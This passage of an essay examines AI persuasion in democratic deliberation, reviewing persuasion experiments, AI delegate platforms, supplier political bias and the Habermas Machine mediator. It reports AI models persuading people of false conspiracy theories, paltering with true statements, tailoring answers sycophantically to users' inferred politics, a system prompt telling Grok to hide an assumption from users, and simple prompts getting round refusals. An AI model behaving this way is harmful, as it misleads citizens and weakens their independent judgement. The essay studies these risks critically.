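The experiments partly support this reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about 7. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. These results are roughly what one would expect if people were responding to the content of the case.

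An argument may also be better because it answers the listener's doubts. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes two experiments on conspiracy theories about attacks on Donald Trump and Charlie Kirk, an American activist. A conversation with an AI lowered people's belief in their chosen theory by about 7 points out of 100 compared with an irrelevant conversation. It also lowered belief more than a static list of information did, by 5.6 points in one experiment and 6.5 in the other, so the list alone did little. The AI could reply to people and the list couldn't, but its advantage may still reflect a better argument as well as a better arguer. If a locksmith is worried about emergency calls, a case that covers them is better for him than one that doesn't.

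However, the reply fails for part of the gap. False claims add nothing to the merits of a case, yet in the British experiments inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. An honest AI avoids this problem, but its listeners may still be giving it trust that they would also have given a dishonest one.

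Even if every claim is true, the fullest statement of one side may also leave the hearer with a worse picture of the whole question, and an argument is "better" in Habermas's sense only when it is better than its rivals. Suppose there are 20 sound points for closing the town centre and 20 against, and Tomasz starts out knowing three of each. A human speaker tells him five more points in favour, leaving him with eight for and three against. If an AI instead tells him all 17 remaining points in favour, he knows 20 for and three against. The AI has taught him far more, but it has also moved him further from the even balance he would see if he knew everything. Whether he is now better placed to vote depends on whether anyone will tell him the 17 points against that he hasn't heard, and in the experiments nobody argued the other side.

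### Would the same AI have convinced him of the opposite?

One test of whether a person agreed freely is whether the same AI, arguing just as well for the opposite view, would have convinced them of that instead. If it would have, the side the AI was assigned explains the person's new opinion better than the merits do.

The check needs care with Tomasz, because he already opposed closure and an AI arguing against it would only have had to leave his view unchanged. It works best on undecided people. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. Except where noted in the table,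 the instructions allowed the AI to lie. The last column adds the two shifts in belief to show how far apart otherwise similar people ended up depending on which side the AI argued.

| AI model | Rise in belief when it argued for | Fall when it argued against | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 25.7 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | 11.9 | 12.9 | 24.8 |
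| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 41.4 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 39.4 |

An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so the merits strongly favoured the case against them. Yet most of these models were about as good at spreading belief as at reducing it. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them. Large changes of mind in that experiment were more common in the direction the merits favoured. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

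The result most relevant to an honest arguer is that the AI limited to true claims was more than twice as effective against the theories as for them. Part of the reason is that it made little effort in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, and in many of these it ended up arguing against the theory. When it did try, it kept 64% of the standard version's effect by arranging true statements to suggest a false conclusion, which the researchers call paltering. GPT-5.2, tested alongside Claude, Gemini and Grok, mostly ignored its instructions to promote the theories and lowered people's belief in them by 14 points.

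Honesty therefore makes an AI's success depend more, but not entirely, on the merits of its case. Honesty would probably make less difference in a town assembly. Most conspiracy theories are false, so an honest advocate soon runs short of arguments for them, but could find plenty for either side of a question about cars. Nobody has tested this on such a policy with an AI limited to true claims.

There are several objections to the reversal check. The plainest is that researchers can't run it on one person, because nobody can hear the case for closure for the first time, forget it, and then hear the case against. Experiments compare groups, and group results say surprisingly little about individuals. Let $p$ be the share of undecided people who end up in favour when the AI argues for closure, and $q$ the share who end up against when it argues against. The share $r$ who would follow the AI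 either way lies between these limits:

$$\max(0,\; p + q - 1) \;\le\; r \;\le\; \min(p, q)$$

If an AI convinces 60% of people when it argues for a claim and 60% when it argues against it, at least 20% of people, and possibly as many as 60%, would have accepted whichever side it argued. If both shares are 45%, it is possible that nobody would have, because the AI might have convinced one set of people of what they were already close to believing and a different set of the reverse.

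Presenting both cases to the same person in turn doesn't fully solve this problem. *Toxic online environments are what makes rational persuasion* (2024) gives the example of someone who hears reasons about a healthy diet but can't judge how strong they are. The side they take may depend on small circumstances, such as who spoke first.

Another objection is that reasonable people *should* be reversible when they hear only one side. If Tomasz learns 17 true points for closure, he ought to become more favourable to it, and if he had learned the 17 points against, less so. This is correct about the points themselves, but he should be careful about concluding anything more from how convincing the AI was. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio here is the chance that the AI would make so convincing a case if closure were a good idea, divided by the chance that it would do so if closure were a bad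 idea. If the AI could argue equally well in both situations, the ratio is 1 and his being convinced is no evidence either way. If the chances were 80% and 40%, the ratio would be 2, and someone who had thought there was a 25% chance that closure was a good idea should now think it is 40%.

A third, deeper objection is that whether a belief is free depends on what did convince someone, not on what might have. Suppose a student has followed a sound proof that there is no largest prime number. A brilliant swindler might have persuaded her that there is one, but her belief seems no less free, and no less hers, because of that. The objection is persuasive about proofs because the hearer can check each step. It is less persuasive about Tomasz, who can't check most of what he hears about shop takings and has to rely partly on the general impression that the case is strong. If he would have had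 the same impression of the opposite case, he has little else to support his belief.

A speaker can also pass the check because of the audience's prejudices rather than the merits of the case. For example, someone who can stir up a town against a group of newcomers, but could never have talked it into welcoming them, passes easily.

So the reversal check doesn't show whether Tomasz agreed freely, and it works better as a test of an arrangement. A council could try the AI on a few hundred undecided residents outside the assembly, with half hearing it argue for one side and half for the other. If the two groups ended up far apart, the council would know that the choice of which side the AI argues would strongly influence the result.

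Miriam wouldn't obviously do better, since she spent her career persuading juries of whatever her client needed. But in the assembly she argues for closure because she has looked into it and thinks it is right, so her support is some evidence that it is. The side the AI argues for is evidence only of what the organisers wanted, unless they let it study the question and choose its side.

### Can giving someone reasons wrong them?

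The discussion so far has assumed that nobody has grounds for complaint if an argument is honest and the hearer can judge it. Many philosophers agree. El-Sayed and colleagues quote Blumenthal-Barby's observation that the standard view in medical ethics is that rational persuasion is "always permissible", because it appeals to people's capacity for reason. Some go further and treat persuasion as a form of respect. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, describes it as an essential way of recognising another person as a rational agent. On this view, an AI that patiently gives Tomasz reasons treats him better than a council that closes the streets and sends him a leaflet.

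El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a permissible process of persuasion can still have harmful results. Someone might persuade you, with good reasons, to give a child a nutritious meal when neither of you knows that the child is allergic to it. Similarly, an AI that knows a great deal about traffic may not know that a particular street floods.

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that offering someone reasons can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of their agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is theirs to work out. Suppose Tomasz tells the AI that he would like to think about the exemption on his own, and it immediately sends him six more reasons. Even if all six are good, he can no longer work through the question himself, as he wanted to, because the answer is in front of him.

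The AI probably can't distrust anybody, but the organisers can, and they may have brought it in because they thought the opponents of closure couldn't weigh the evidence without help. In that case, Tsai's worry applies to the organisers. The worry is more serious when the arguer is very capable, since it will nearly always have the next reason ready before the listener has thought of it.

Tsai's critics disagree about how to describe the wrong. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning it interferes with a person's inquiry for the good of that inquiry. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* accepts that offering reasons can be disrespectful but argues that the wrong is going against the person's will. On this second account, the AI does Tomasz no wrong by arguing well if he asked it to argue with him and can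 tell it to stop.

Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, thinks that something objectionable often remains. People hold many of their political beliefs partly for personal reasons, such as loyalty to friends, and they also take pride in having reasoned their way to them. Say that Tomasz opposes closure partly because everyone in his trade association does. Marshall thinks that a persuader then has three options, all of them uncomfortable:

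1. Talk only about traffic and ignore what the belief does for him, which is insensitive.
2. Tell him that he is really just siding with his friends, which is uncivil.
3. Quietly find a way for him to change his mind without losing face, which treats his loyalties as strings to pull.

Marshall calls himself "pro-persuasion" and thinks other considerations can justify persuading people anyway. He also allows that fully informed, rational consent can remove the disrespect, even where the persuader uses underhanded tricks. But it is hard to give fully informed consent to a far better arguer, because people can't easily know how something that understands persuasion better than they do might persuade them. Tomasz can reasonably consent to a known risk, such as a 48% chance of switching sides, but he may not be able to consent in the same way to an AI whose effect on people like him nobody has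 measured.

### Convincing people and ruling them

Two further arguments come from theories about who should hold political power. They are strong arguments against rule by a superior mind, but they don't apply directly to persuasion by one.

In her 2020 book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Lafont argues against arrangements that ask citizens to defer blindly, which means accepting decisions they cannot scrutinise or influence. For this reason, she objects both to rule by experts and to letting mini-publics make binding decisions. The members of a mini-public change their views by deliberating, but everyone else hasn't been through that process, so most of the public might reject the result. Lafont thinks the only acceptable route to better policies is the long one of changing fellow citizens' minds.

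An AI that convinces Tomasz seems to take the long route, since it doesn't ask him to defer. But people don't always know whether they have been convinced or have deferred. One way to find out is to ask Tomasz to explain his new view to a neighbour who still opposes closure. If he can give the reasons and answer a question or two, he can fairly be called convinced. If he can only report that the AI explained it very well, he has deferred to it, even though it never told him to. The AI's skill makes such deference more likely, because a person who has lost every argument with it may stop checking its arguments. And even if everyone it wins over in the assembly is truly convinced, Lafont's objection to binding decisions by mini-publics still applies just as strongly to the residents outside.

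In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund rejects the argument that the wise should rule. That argument has three steps: there are better and worse answers to political questions, some people know them better than others, and their knowledge entitles them to authority over everyone else. Estlund is willing to grant that some people know better but denies that this gives them authority. He argues that authority needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that claims to superior wisdom fail this test for the same reason they fail to justify unequal influence.

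Arguing with someone doesn't involve claiming authority over them. Tomasz can accept a reason the AI gives him without thinking it has a right to be obeyed, just as a student can learn from her mathematics teacher without thinking the teacher has a right to rule. So Estlund's argument doesn't count against honest persuasion, but it does rule out saying that the 52 members whom the AI failed to convince should give way because it knows better.

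But the difference between convincing people and ruling them depends on how reliably the arguer succeeds. Suppose an AI could persuade 95 of every 100 opponents, whichever side it took. The residents would still cast their own votes, and each could give reasons, yet whoever chose the AI's side would in effect have chosen the policy. Estlund's question about what entitles that person to do so would be fair, and they could hardly answer that they know which policy is right.

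A different AI might persuade 95 of every 100 opponents to support the better policy, but only five of every 100 to support the worse one. Anyone who used it to argue for the worse policy would persuade few people, so choosing its side would give them much less power. The residents would have good reason to listen to this AI and very little reason to listen to the other, but they couldn't tell from a single conversation which one they were talking to.

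## Would giving every citizen a capable AI restore equality?

If the organisers gave each of the 130 members the same AI on the same tablet and let them use it to argue whatever they liked, opponents of the closure could no longer complain that only the other side had one.

### An assistant for every member

People who argue badly now would gain most. The AI in Hackenburg's experiments outdid both elite debaters and ordinary people. So if Miriam and the shop worker who shakes when he speaks both send their neighbours messages drafted by the same AI, much of the gap between them should close, at least in writing. The shop worker also remains answerable for what he sends, because he has read and adopted it.

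Giving each side an equally good AI would also correct some of the one-sidedness of the experiments. Tomasz could then hear the 17 points against closure that he was missing as well as the 17 in favour.

Members would not have time to hear everyone's arguments. In a group of 130, if every member's assistant put its case to every other member at the pace of the AI in the experiments, about 37 claims in 14 minutes, each person would sit through 129 conversations, lasting 30 hours in total and containing almost 4,800 claims. Nobody would do this, so members would ask their assistants to read the incoming messages and pass on anything important, and could easily go on to let the assistants reply. Giving everyone an AI to help them argue therefore tends to lead to AI delegates arguing with one another.

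### How one delegate system works

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe a public website where AI delegates already do something like this. When they wrote, it had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates. If Tomasz signed up, his agent would go through these steps:

1. *Interview.* The agent asks Tomasz about his views and writes whatever it judges worth keeping into a memory, a plain text document that it uses in every later debate.
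2. *Joining.* Tomasz sets how often the agent should look for new debates. Each time, it joins those on which it judges that it knows his views well enough. He can also send it to a particular debate, and then it interviews him on that topic first.
3. *Opinion.* The agent writes a short opinion on his behalf.
4. *Proposal.* It can read everyone's opinions. If it judges that an important position is missing, it drafts a statement that the whole group might adopt.
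5. *Ranking.* Every agent ranks all the draft statements, and the software picks a winner from the rankings.
6. *Revision.* Tomasz can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking or any statement his agent wrote, and the software then recalculates the winner. A weekly email shows him one recent action, which another language model has picked as the likeliest to misrepresent him.

The software picks the winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that can choose a winner even when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose nine delegates rank three statements about the town centre: close it but exempt emergency trades ("exemptions"), close only the high street ("one street"), or improve the buses before closing anything ("buses first").

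| Delegates | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exemptions | One street | Buses first |
| 3 | One street | Buses first | Exemptions |
| 2 | Buses first | Exemptions | One street |

Exemptions beats one street by 6 to 3, one street beats buses first by 7 to 2, and buses first beats exemptions by 5 to 4, so every statement loses to another. The Schulze method compares chains of majorities, where a chain's strength is its smallest majority. The chain from exemptions to one street to buses first has majorities of 6 and 7, so its strength is 6. The chain from buses first back to exemptions has a strength of only 5, so exemptions beats buses first. Exemptions also beats one street, again by 6 to 5, so it wins.

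Agents can add statements at any time. The software places each new statement in the middle of every other agent's ranking until that agent next looks at the debate. In the meantime, the result partly reflects preferences that no agent or user has expressed.

Habermolt's agents read opinions, draft statements and rank them, but they don't talk to one another. This is closer to voting on a set of motions than to a discussion. Low and colleagues mention direct conversation between agents as a largely unexplored alternative.

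### What happened on Habermolt

The delegates tended to sound alike. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions within each debate were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, and those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions from memory began with "Technical safety governance is", although almost all of these agents had substantial notes on their users. Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions.

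The opinions might be similar simply because the users agree. Just 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview on a subject may hold more unusual views about it. But agreement among users can hardly explain why two-thirds of the agents chose the same opening words. Low and colleagues suspect that agents express the model's own view of a topic instead of drawing on what they know about their users. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar (0.747), so using models from different suppliers may not help much.

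Low and colleagues also compared Habermolt's winning statements with the results of nine other methods in ten debates, using two language models as judges. Both judges rated Habermolt's statements the most representative of the agents' opinions, but gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being concrete enough to act on. A single model asked to write one specific statement scored higher on concreteness, at 3.9 and 2.9. One judge thought this specific statement represented the agents better than a baseline in 26% of comparisons, and the other in 87%. Because the judges disagreed so much, the scores are weak evidence of whether the users themselves would have recognised their views.

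Users were supposed to correct agents that misrepresented them, but they rarely did. Of the 91 people whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been content, but many had probably never read what their agents wrote. Correcting an agent's memory affects only its later opinions. To change what it has already said in other debates, the user has to find and edit each opinion, which is harder the more opinions the agent has submitted.

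### Delegates that argue over a budget

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI delegates that talk to one another. An agent interviewed each person and then joined a group discussion under an alias. Each agent sent one message per round while a separate AI drafted and revised the policy.

The researchers began with 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, in which the delegates represented invented people. The delegates agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. To create a real conflict, the researchers then asked them to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. They measured each person's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one that person wanted:

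$$\text{similarity} = 100 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4}|p_i - g_i|$$

Here $p_i$ is the percentage the person wanted for priority $i$ and $g_i$ is the percentage the group gave it. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group gave each priority 25, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

Across 5,947 budget discussions, again with invented people, the researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions. Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their preferences in numbers or spoke later in the round. Exaggerated numbers worked better than no numbers but worse than honest ones. Logical arguments and personal stories worked equally well. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on any of the four rival models, and agents on Mistral Large had less.

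Two citizens with the same access to AI delegates may still have unequal influence, because one of them knows to ask for a long-winded, stubborn delegate. An organiser could limit message length, rotate the speaking order and give everyone the same model, but stubbornness is harder to regulate. Each citizen has a reason to choose a stubborn delegate whatever the others do, and a group made up entirely of stubborn delegates might not reach a decision. Anthis and colleagues varied the instructions separately for each agent, so they didn't test such a group.

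The last experiment was preregistered and had 746 American participants. Each took part in three ways of setting a budget for AI safety, in random order.

| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued in person with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Delegate | Gave an interview, after which an agent argued for them | 6.9 |
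| Single AI | Gave an interview, after which one AI wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

Participants liked speaking for themselves best, then having an AI delegate, then handing their views to a single AI. They rated the delegate process about as fair as direct discussion. Most thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt their agent had been "steamrolled". Participants with less cooperative agents liked delegation more, which gives people another reason to choose stubborn agents. Eighty percent of all participants were moderately or extremely worried that somebody could manipulate such a system to gain undue influence.

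Even in the direct discussion, the other speakers were AI agents, so the study doesn't show how delegates compare with a conversation between citizens. Participants split evenly when asked which of those two they would prefer.

### Voices without listeners

AI delegates can speak for people who would otherwise be absent. A woman who cleans offices in the evening can't attend a planning hearing, but her delegate could interview her on the bus. Oregon's community meetings went ahead without the poor citizens whose health care would be rationed, and delegates might have put their interests into the record. This would be a considerable gain, because in most public decisions nobody raises the interests of the people who stay away.

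But deliberative democrats also expect exchanging reasons to affect the people who give them. Suppose all 130 members send delegates to the assembly. By Sunday evening the delegates have exchanged thousands of messages, given every member's interests an equal voice, and agreed on closure with exemptions. The members then get the result by email. The mother who wants her children to play in the street never learns why Tomasz can't tell in advance which jobs are emergencies, and he never hears about her children. Cohen hoped that having to justify themselves to others would change what people want, but members whose delegates do the justifying can go on wanting the same things.

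People may still change their views when an AI argues for them. Participants in Anthis's study altered their own preferred budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after a delegate had argued for them, compared with 15.4 after arguing in person. Part of each change must be ordinary inconsistency, since people who divide a budget twice seldom do it identically. The interview may account for some of the rest, because it made people think about the topic. The 1.5-point difference is small but statistically reliable, and it might be larger if the people arguing in person had met other citizens instead of AI agents.

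Designers also have to decide whether a delegate may concede a point. If Tomasz's delegate can change its position when it meets a good argument, he may end up committed to a view he has never considered. If it can't, the delegates are bargaining from fixed positions, even if they exchange reasons. Elected representatives face the same choice, but a representative who changes her mind has heard the reasons herself, can explain them to her voters and may lose her seat. A delegate could instead bring Tomasz the strongest objection it had met and ask him what he thinks. He would then hear the reason himself and might change his mind, but this would take up some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

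Some researchers hope to build digital twins, models that reproduce what a particular person would say or do. Low and colleagues cite a test that Jarrett and colleagues proposed in 2025, under which a delegate represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached with that person present. Suppose Tomasz's twin passes this test and ends up supporting closure. We would then know that attending would have convinced him. This might satisfy a democrat who requires only that a decision *could* win free and reasoned agreement, which is Cohen's basic test, but it would not satisfy Habermas, who thought that people had to actually hold the discussion. Tomasz himself still opposes closure and hasn't heard the argument that would have changed his mind. Lafont's objection to blind deference would apply to him even though he is deferring to a copy of himself.

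Present systems are far from producing such a twin. In their review of earlier work, Anthis and colleagues report that AI delegates have predicted people's policy choices better than political orientation did, but that agents with distinct political positions drift during a debate towards the position the model already favoured.

### Depending on the supplier

If delegates drift towards the model's own position, the company that trained the model influences all of them at once. Giving every member the same AI does not prevent this. No member has an advantage over another, but all 130 depend on the supplier for which positions the AI will argue and how well.

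AI suppliers already limit which topics their models will discuss and which positions they will argue for. Anthis and colleagues had to drop 53 of their 6,000 planned budget discussions because models refused to discuss biological research. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, GPT-5.2 mostly ignored instructions to promote conspiracy theories. Both limits are easy to defend, but a company could use the same methods to weaken its model's arguments for a policy such as a rent freeze.

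An AI could favor one side without refusing to argue for the other. Suppose it is slightly better at arguing for closure than against it, so that when two copies argue the question in front of an undecided resident, closure wins 53 times out of 100. No resident could notice this in her own conversations, and an investigator would need the results of more than a thousand such contests to tell 53% from an even chance with the usual statistical confidence.

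Even if suppliers never steer what citizens' AI assistants say, their power to do so could still make citizens less free on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defined domination as "the capacity to interfere on an arbitrary basis" in choices that another person is in a position to make. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere, but the slave still lives at his mercy. Interference isn't arbitrary when those who interfere have to follow the interests and ideas of the people affected, as a government must when voters can remove it. Applying Pettit's account to AI means examining whether suppliers could steer the assistants, and whether citizens have an effective check on them if they do.

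Tomasz can protect himself from his own assistant by changing supplier, but his neighbours' assistants will still influence how they vote, and their votes decide whether he can drive into town.

Monti thinks suppliers also gain power over the words in which citizens think about what matters. He builds on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who observed that people judge their own desires, for example as admirable or contemptible, in a language they share with their community. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses "value capture" to describe a person's rich or half-formed values being replaced by an institution's explicit version, as when a teacher who wanted children to love reading comes to care mainly about test scores. Nguyen thinks the institution's version is typically simpler, but Monti argues that chatbots can capture values without simplifying them, because they can adapt their language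 to each conversation while still favouring some ways of evaluating things over others. He calls this linguistic value capture, and considers it a form of domination because the companies that influence the vocabulary aren't accountable to the people who use it.

Suppose every member's assistant describes the closure as a choice between a "liveable" centre and "convenience". A woman who drives her disabled father to the pharmacy then has to argue that her convenience matters, when she means that he needs his medicine. Nobody has told her anything false, and she can object to the word, but her 129 neighbours have been using it for weeks.

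Monti presents this as a risk but doesn't measure it. Newspapers, churches and schools have long supplied political vocabulary without a vote, so his argument is strongest if a few AI systems replace many competing sources. He also counts chatbots' erratic use of evaluative language as an arbitrary influence. This part is weaker, because domination in Pettit's sense requires someone who holds power over others, and erratic wording that nobody controls gives nobody that power.

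In *Artificial intelligence and the public arena*, Jungherr and Schroeder (2023) raise a similar worry from the study of media. Their public arena is the news outlets, digital platforms and other channels through which a society sees itself and argues about common concerns. They predicted that AI would strengthen whoever controls these channels. For example, a chatbot that answers a question directly keeps attention that a list of links would have sent to newspapers, which weakens the newspapers' finances. They also expected AI to pull content towards the average of what people have already written, making challenges to the status quo less visible. Outsiders would struggle to contest any of this because they can't assess how the systems work.

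Habermolt's lookalike opinions fit the prediction about averages. The political evidence fits it less well, because models from different companies lean in different directions.

### Evidence that suppliers steer

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked models to describe political figures in several languages. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports that the published study found that models tend to take on the outlook of the companies and countries that build them. This might be an unintended effect of the text that companies train on.

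The contrast was much starker before the 2026 American midterm elections. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study by Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. The researchers used developer interfaces to ask two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and state governor, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI, named Republicans in 92% of its answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named Democrats in 97%. The two models chose the same candidate in fewer than one race in ten.

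The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same question. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect what most people experience, while Parikh said that simple prompts got round the refusals. He is also right that the leaning matters even when users don't ask for a candidate, because the models looked up different issues. ChatGPT searched more for positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more for positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. A voter who only asked which issues were at stake could therefore get a different picture of the election from each.

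UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* reports that Parikh later repeated 30 of the races with web search switched off. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one. Grok chose the Democrat in three and made no choice in the other 27. GPT's leaning therefore seems to come from the model itself, and Grok's mostly from what it searches for and reads. Each request to Grok also carried about 1,240 extra tokens (short pieces of text) that the researchers could neither see nor remove, so nobody outside the company could tell whether they related to politics. Jungherr and Schroeder worried about this kind of obstacle to outside assessment.

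None of this proves that a company set out to steer voters. The clearest evidence of deliberate steering comes from July 2025, when xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*, an opinion piece that draws on reporting by The Verge and NBC News, quotes an instruction to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". In the same instruction, xAI told Grok that it needn't mention this assumption to the user. Grok then produced antisemitic posts about Hollywood, a subject on which it had earlier criticised "antisemitic myths". The prompt may not be the whole explanation, because Grok's answers vary from one attempt to the next and xAI may have made other changes.

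By March 2026, xAI was using its model's politics as a selling point. A spokesperson called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence", according to Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. OpenAI told Fox News that, by its own measurement, fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed detectable political bias. ChatGPT could choose Democrats 97% of the time under pressure and still fit that figure, because few users demand a candidate's name.

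A supplier can also treat citizens differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested systems from six developers with scripted users who asked the same questions and differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. Grok accommodated conservative users but gave liberals centrist answers, even on topics such as gun control where the user had revealed no view. If the whole assembly used such a system, its members would have equal access to it but get different advice.

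This also makes steering harder to detect. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that all six models it tested answered the usual test questions more like Democrats than Republicans. But the wording of those questions contains clues about who is asking, and the models seem to adjust their answers to suit that person. An inspector may therefore measure a different slant from the one Tomasz gets.

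Pettit's account of domination requires only a capacity to interfere and the lack of an effective check. The change to Grok shows the capacity. The evidence on checks is more mixed, because journalists could read the new prompt and users noticed the posts within days. Such public attention can expose crude steering, but it is unlikely to expose an AI that argues one side of a local planning question slightly better than the other.

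### Cheap advocacy and poor campaigns

Politics is already unequal, which the case against suppliers can obscure. Rich campaigns buy consultants, lawyers and canvassers, and poor ones mostly do without. A tenants' group could not have afforded professional canvassers like those in Hackenburg's experiments, but it can afford an AI that outperformed them. A supplier that serves every campaign on the same terms may harm equality less than a donor who funds a single campaign. Jungherr and Schroeder themselves acknowledge that digital media have helped politically marginalised groups.

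How much cheaper advocacy helps a poor campaign depends on what it lacked. If it lacked money, lower prices don't close the gap when the rich campaign also buys more. Simon cites costs of $100 per persuaded voter without chatbots and $48 to $75 with them. At those costs, a campaign with $10,000 could once persuade 100 voters and can now persuade 133 to 208, while a campaign with $1 million goes from 10,000 to between 13,300 and 20,800. The rich campaign still persuades a hundred times as many people, and its lead has grown from 9,900 voters to at least 13,200.

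Citizens' AIs help most where a campaign needs one competent piece of work that it couldn't previously get. If a developer brings a consultant's report to a planning hearing, the residents need somebody to find its weak assumption. Once an AI can do that for a few pounds, the residents have expert analysis, as the developer always did, and a second report would help the developer much less than the first analysis helped them. The gain should be largest in hearings and official consultations, where officials have to read what people submit, and smallest in mass campaigns, which compete for voters' attention.

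This gain also makes poor campaigns more dependent than rich ones on AI suppliers. If a company changes how its AI argues about housing, or stops it from doing so, the developer can go back to his consultant, but the tenants' group would have to find another supplier or go without an advocate.

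## Can an AI mediate between citizens without deciding for them?

So far, the AI systems in the town assembly have argued for either the organisers or a member. The organisers could instead ask an AI to read what all 130 members think and write a statement that most of them could accept. This AI mediator would not argue for a side, and the members would still judge the result. But it would choose the words, and when the best writer available has written a text, people may accept it without noticing everything they are agreeing to.

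### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-known AI mediator and called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe it as a "caucus mediator", meaning one that hears from each person privately and then proposes something they might all accept. A group usually has five members, who never talk to one another. They spend about 15 minutes on each question:

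1. *Opinions.* Each member has five minutes to write a private paragraph saying what they think and why. The average length was 65 words.
2. *Drafts.* A language model reads the paragraphs and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. *Predicted rankings.* A smaller model predicts from each member's paragraph how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
4. *Simulated election.* The software combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, the voting rule that Habermolt also uses, and keeps the winning draft. It repeats the drafting and the election until it has several winners to show.
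5. *Real vote.* Members rate and rank these winners, and the same voting rule picks the group's choice.
6. *Critique.* Members write privately what they would change. The system drafts and selects revised statements in the same way, and members rank those too.
7. *Final choice.* Each member says whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

One model drafts statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. Members vote only on drafts that win a simulated election based on those predictions. The drafting model was trained on statements that 2,473 participants in earlier rounds had rated highly, and the predicting model on how those participants had ranked statements.

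Suppose five members of the assembly use the machine and, to keep things simple, it writes three drafts. *Full closure* would close the town centre to all cars. *Exemptions* would close it but let in emergency trades and anyone driving a disabled person. *Trial* would close it on Sundays for six months and then let the assembly decide. The smaller model predicts these rankings:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
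|---|---|---|---|
| Miriam | Full closure | Exemptions | Trial |
| The mother who wants a street to play in | Full closure | Exemptions | Trial |
| The woman who drives her disabled father | Exemptions | Trial | Full closure |
| Tomasz | Trial | Exemptions | Full closure |
| The shop worker | Trial | Exemptions | Full closure |

Only one of the five members ranks the exemptions draft first, so it would come last if only first choices counted. But it beats both full closure and the trial by 3 to 2, and the Schulze method always selects a draft that beats every other one head to head. The method favours a text that most people find acceptable over one that a faction strongly prefers. It also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when a model may write the same compromise several times in slightly different words.

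If the model misreads one person's paragraph, it can change what all five people get to vote on. Suppose the woman who drives her father wrote only, "He has to get to the pharmacy, whatever you do", and the model wrongly predicted that she would rank the trial above exemptions. The trial would then beat both exemptions and full closure by 3 to 2, and the exemptions statement would drop out before anyone had read it. She could still ask for exemptions in her critique, and another round of drafting might bring the statement back.

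### What the 2024 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments in the UK with a total of 5,734 participants. To compare the machine with people, they formed 75 groups and randomly chose one person in each to mediate. These mediators had some training and were promised a generous bonus for each statement their group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over people who weren't professionals, and this version of the task had no critique round. The machine also wrote longer statements (126 words on average against 105), though its lead in members' endorsement remained after adjusting for length.

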